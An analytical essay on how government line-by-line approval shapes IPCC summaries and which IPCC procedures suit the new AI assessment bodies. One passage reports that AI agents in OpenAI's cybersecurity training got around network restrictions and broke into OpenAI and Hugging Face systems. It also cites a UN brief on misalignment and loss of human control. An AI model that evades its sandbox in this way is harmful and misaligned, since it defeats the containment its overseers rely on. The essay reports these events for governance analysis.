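At the March 2023 session on the AR6 Synthesis Report, Finland tried to have the summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The opening of the approved summary attributes emissions to "unsustainable energy use", land use, lifestyles and patterns of consumption, as quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

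Fossil fuels are the largest source of greenhouse gas emissions, so the underlying reports would have supported at least a milder version of Finland's line. Governments need consensus to add a true statement as well as to keep one, and leaving one out attracts less notice than deleting a figure. The approved summary still includes a warning that existing fossil fuel infrastructure, without further abatement, would emit more carbon dioxide than a 1.5°C limit allows.

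A year earlier, Saudi Arabia had used a subtler method on Working Group III's summary, trying to add a single word. Hughes counts seven recorded attempts to insert "unabated", which limits a statement about fossil fuels to those burned without capturing the carbon dioxide.

### Evidence from the drafts

Famous disputes are a poor guide to what approval usually does to a text. Mach and colleagues compared the approved versions of all eight AR4 and AR5 summaries with the drafts that governments had received for their last written comments. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. The average AR5 summary went from 8,309 words to 10,518.

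Contentious passages also tended to grow. A passage on the apparent slowdown in warming after 1998, which sceptics had emphasised, went from 54 words to 128. Two summaries had unusually many deletions. Working Group II's in 2007 lost 47 words for every 100 added, and Working Group III's in 2014 lost 33. Accounts of both sessions describe them as unusually bad-tempered.

The researchers classified all 886 revisions to one summary, Working Group II's from 2014. The authors had made 598 of them, about two thirds, before the session opened, in response to written comments. These mostly improved clarity and scientific rigour. The 288 made during the session more often made the text more relevant to policy or added examples, and they accounted for 46% of the summary's growth in length.

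During approval, half the summaries became easier to read and half became harder, according to a standard score based on word and sentence length. Ideas became better connected in most of them. The drafts were full of jargon and remained so after approval.

This is the most thorough study of its kind, but Chris Field, one of its four authors, had co-chaired the group whose revisions they classified. The researchers relied on their own knowledge of why each change was made, but a change meant to add balance may also weaken a finding, and word counts can't show whether it did. A longer summary doesn't necessarily help readers either. Working Group III's 2022 summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suggests that some governments may have wanted a document that was harder to use.

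A newer study, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026), collected 4,954 government comments on the draft of that 2022 summary and analysed 3,646 that each made a single substantive point about one passage. IPCC authors incorporated 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion. Governments were more successful when academics from their own country had written the relevant chapters. For a passage on energy demand, where British academics made up 12% of the team, the British government's chance of success rose by about nine percentage points.

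Countries that supply many authors get more of what they ask for. Crippa and Bayer compared comments on the same passage and allowed for some governments being more persuasive in general. They think academics favour their home governments for the sake of their careers, but their own experiment does not support this. They showed 167 IPCC authors invented comments, varying the government named beside them, and the academics did not favour their own. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, however, and real author teams decide together. A simpler possible explanation is that a government with its own experts on a subject can ask them for advice, and so writes better comments on it.

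### Ownership and its price

Defenders of approval say it gives governments ownership of the findings, because a government that has agreed to every line cannot easily dispute them in climate talks. They also think it improves the text. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the process "a little jewel" because scientists can test their explanations on the people who will use them. De Pryck, who is more critical, agrees that most government comments make the summary clearer.

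Approval has given governments a weaker sense of ownership over the findings than its defenders hoped. In October 2018 the United States approved the summary on 1.5°C of warming but put on record that it did not endorse all the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision by the COP24 climate summit to "welcome" the report. Still, the disclaimer suggests that the United States thought approval carried some weight, and campaigners now use approved summaries as evidence in court.

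The sense of ownership that approval creates does not spread far beyond the delegates. The British government approved the 2022 summary, but *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) found that many of the country's legislators had not absorbed one of its central messages.

Critics answer that governments gain this ownership by removing or blurring what matters most for policy. David Victor, a lead author in 2014, told National Geographic that an ideal system would separate diplomats and scientists more firmly. Defenders can reply that heavy deletions are rare and that the chapters remain intact. This answers the charge of censorship well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of blurring because most policymakers never open the chapters. De Pryck adds that authors sometimes censor themselves when they expect a government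 to object. Comparing drafts would not reveal findings they left out from the start.

Solid evidence supports the complaint that approval favours well-staffed delegations. Hughes found that 177 countries attended at least one of the Synthesis Report approvals studied, and that 104 of them typically sent one person, who cannot attend two contact groups at once. In the AR6 Working Group sessions, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

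Smaller delegations sometimes speak more than larger ones. Japan sent the largest delegations on average but spoke much less than India, whose teams were far smaller. Three Caribbean states, Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago, made 6% of the interventions, twice China's share. Small countries can also coordinate with allies and borrow expertise. Three of the four people in Saint Kitts and Nevis's delegation to the 2023 session came from Climate Analytics, a research institute. This helps a country with a clear cause and willing partners, but it does little for a lone delegate whose ministry has never had time to review the draft.

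Some researchers want the IPCC to promote the technical summaries, which governments do not edit line by line. Others want to give the most political questions to a separate body, free of government influence. Either change would protect findings like the 2014 income groups, but governments would not have agreed to them.

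## Choosing which IPCC procedures to use for AI

Two international bodies now assess AI for governments, and neither needs governments to approve what it publishes. Like the IPCC, both summarise existing research without recommending policies. They left out most of the IPCC's structure and procedures, including the plenary of governments, the permanent working groups and the three compulsory rounds of review.

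### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They and several others, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would regularly tell governments what AI can do, what risks it poses and what is likely to come next. They wanted researchers rather than diplomats to run it, so it would have resembled the IPCC only loosely. Suleyman and Amodei led companies whose products such a panel would have assessed.

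The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, doubted that one body could do everything people wanted from an IPCC for AI. Including more countries and interests wins political support, but it slows the work and makes its purpose less clear. Insisting on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but excludes the newest information, which AI companies hold. Carnegie therefore recommended several complementary efforts. The UN would run a process that closely involved member states, as the IPCC does, while independent scientists would keep producing a faster report on the risks of advanced AI.

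Two such bodies now exist, but governments have much less say in the UN's than Carnegie recommended.

### The International AI Safety Report

The faster report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the next in February 2026.

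The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the first edition that give the Chair far more power than the IPCC's Chair has. Bengio, the Chair, decides the scope, appoints the writers and has the final say on the wording. Each participating government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts, but governments do not nominate the writers. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one panel member, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

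The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its advisers' role as "technical feedback only", and no government has a veto. The Chair tries to reach consensus among the advisers and decides if they can't agree. An adviser who still disagrees with the near-final text can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. A footnote matters less than at the IPCC, because the Chair's text goes ahead whether or not the adviser agrees.

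Shorter updates on single topics appear between the annual reports. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) covered only technical safeguards and risk management, and came out about three months before the next full report. Bengio also chairs the updates, and the advisers have the same limited role in them.

The arrangement is light but depends on one country. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until participating countries find a long-term home for it.

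### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add thematic briefs when they see a need. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

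Anyone could apply to join the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended a list of 40, giving "due consideration" to government nominations, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The 40 come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

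Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the list went to the Assembly. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen. Governments voted on these experts, which they can't do with IPCC authors. They have no vote on what the experts write.

By the end of November 2026 the UN panel had published three documents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, after three months of work that included one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. On 21 September it issued a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. A brief on national AI capacity followed in November, before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel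 said in the brief that countries can benefit from AI by adapting openly available models or building narrower systems. The next annual report is due in May 2027.

In the table below, the IPCC column is based on Appendix A and the IPCC's practice, the middle column on the rules published by the UK government, and the last column on the UN General Assembly resolution.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
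|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates and selects experts | Governments, observers and bureaus nominate; bureaus select | The Chair selects the writers; governments nominate the advisers | Open call, with government nominations; the Secretary-General proposes 40; the General Assembly appoints |
| Literature assessment or new research | Literature, with priority for peer-reviewed work | Literature, including work without peer review | Existing research |
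| Division into working groups | Three permanent groups and a task force | One writing group | None fixed; members may create them |
| Outside review | Two rounds open to experts, two to governments (one of them joint) | Advisers comment on drafts; no open review required | Informal consultation; no review required |
| Government approval | Line by line, for summaries | None | None |
| Length of cycle | Six or seven years | About one year, plus updates | One year, plus thematic briefs |

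### Speed

AI changes too fast for the IPCC's calendar. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Working Group I's AR6 report took about 27 months from first review to approval. At the rates in that study, AI systems would have changed beyond recognition in the meantime:

27 months ÷ 7 = 3.9 doublings, or tasks about 14 times as long

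27 months ÷ 4 = 6.75 doublings, or tasks about 108 times as long

An annual report has room for one eight-week round of open review, which would take less than half the doubling time even at the faster rate. Annual government approval would be harder to arrange, given the many one-person delegations and the dispute over the AR7 timetable.

The UN panel's brief on AI agents shows that a small panel can work quickly. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its analysis about two months later.

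The UN panel gained speed by checking less. It published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and released its preliminary report before the wider consultation it is planning with outside experts. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, notes that the briefs face less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A body with no compulsory review is more likely to make mistakes like the IPCC's Himalayan glacier date. But the UN panel can correct them faster than the IPCC's error protocol allows, because it posts each new version of a brief at the same address.

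A compromise, proposed by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), would be for working groups to report every six months, alongside a slower main report that governments would approve.

### Evidence that companies hold

AI companies know things about their systems that nobody has published in a journal. The brief on agents relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A rule that admitted only peer-reviewed papers would have made the brief impossible to write.

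IPCC authors may cite company reports. The IPCC also requires that reviewers have access to unpublished sources, which would be harder to arrange for AI because a company may show a document to a few experts if they agree to keep it secret. Neither the IPCC nor the AI bodies can force anyone to disclose anything. Governments can, at least within their own borders, so the companies' control of the evidence is a poor reason to limit governments' involvement.

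There is better reason to worry about influence from industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's report warns against safety assessments by developers, but its own claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea. Oweke counts four of the 40 panel members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

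Candidates had to declare their interests, but the preliminary report did not include the declarations. The IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential too, though a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to go further by making declarations public and setting rules on when a member must step aside.

### A young and disputed literature

Much research on AI is only a few years old, and experts disagree about basic questions. The UN panel could not tell whether gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy, what AI will do to jobs overall, or how well existing rules on AI work. If it had to negotiate an agreed sentence on each, it might have very little to publish.

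The IPCC's confidence scale was designed to handle disagreement, and its separate ratings help readers tell a well-studied controversy from a little-studied question. The preliminary report gives only a "broad consensus" and a disclaimer that no member need endorse every point, so readers can't tell which points divided the members. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to use calibrated language like the IPCC's and to explain how it decides when its members disagree.

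The likelihood scale would be harder to adopt because it requires defensible probabilities. The brief on agents does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. A percentage would have made the brief look more like an IPCC report but no more reliable.

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the preliminary report gives so much space to catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems and so little to the everyday harms of existing ones. They suspect that the research interests of prominent members influenced the choice. At the IPCC, people can at least tell that governments chose the topics, though the dropped volume on marine carbon removal shows the drawback of giving them that power.

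### A hold on the text for every state

Approval by consensus would let any government block a sentence about AI, and the United States and China would have the strongest reasons to do so. According to the preliminary report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A finding about the dangers of such models would affect both countries' industries as directly as a sentence on fossil fuels affects Saudi Arabia's.

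The American delegate told the General Assembly that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments could influence. Given this view, the United States might object to everything in an approval session, or it might stay away, as it now does from the IPCC. If it stayed away, the other governments could agree more easily, but the most important country in AI would not see the result as its own.

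The Oxford proposal would keep government approval but remove the veto. A council could amend the wording by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final report the same way if consensus failed. Defenders of the proposal can point to the UN General Assembly, which uses that majority for its most important decisions. If the council had the Assembly's 193 members and all of them voted, two thirds would be 129, and the 134 developing countries in Oweke's former bloc could reach that number on their own. An outvoted government couldn't hold up the report, but it could fairly say it never agreed to it. Majority approval would also let governments rewrite scientific findings, the feature of the IPCC that critics like least.

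This is the strongest reason for departing from the IPCC, because no change to the calendar or the rules on sources would remove the problem.

### Reasons to keep governments involved

Developing countries wanted a larger role for governments in the UN panel than they got. Oweke recalls that during the negotiations they asked for a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and for more say in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke thinks a panel cut off from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore.

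Approval has a mixed record of preventing this, as the American disclaimer on the IPCC's 2018 summary showed. The UN panel gives governments other ties to its work. The General Assembly appoints the members and can question the co-chairs up to twice a year. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, paid part of the costs, but the panel has not said how much each gave or on what conditions.

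A more convincing reason to involve governments is to include countries beyond the leaders in AI. About 30 governments nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel covers more of the world, but more than 150 UN member states have no national on it. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models themselves, so they depend on reports like these more than the United States or China does. The brief on AI capacity suggests that the panel can address poorer countries' concerns without their governments approving the text. Still, neither body's rules give every government the right to comment on a draft. Inviting written comments from all governments, as the IPCC has done for decades, would include the missing countries without giving any government a veto.

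Agreed wording is most useful when governments are about to negotiate, and they do not yet have much to negotiate about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the UN panel presents its annual report, lasts up to two days a year and makes no binding rules. AI has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement's global stocktake. This may change, because the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends using the panel's work to guide those talks.

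If governments later want an agreed text, they could negotiate a short statement of the findings they accept and leave the scientists' report unchanged. This would fit the advice of the United Nations University (2025), which argues that scientific bodies keep their credibility when someone else does the regulating. Readers could also compare the two documents to see which findings governments had refused to accept. Governments that want more control over the report itself could ask for it in 2027, when the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference as part of its review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that led to the panel.
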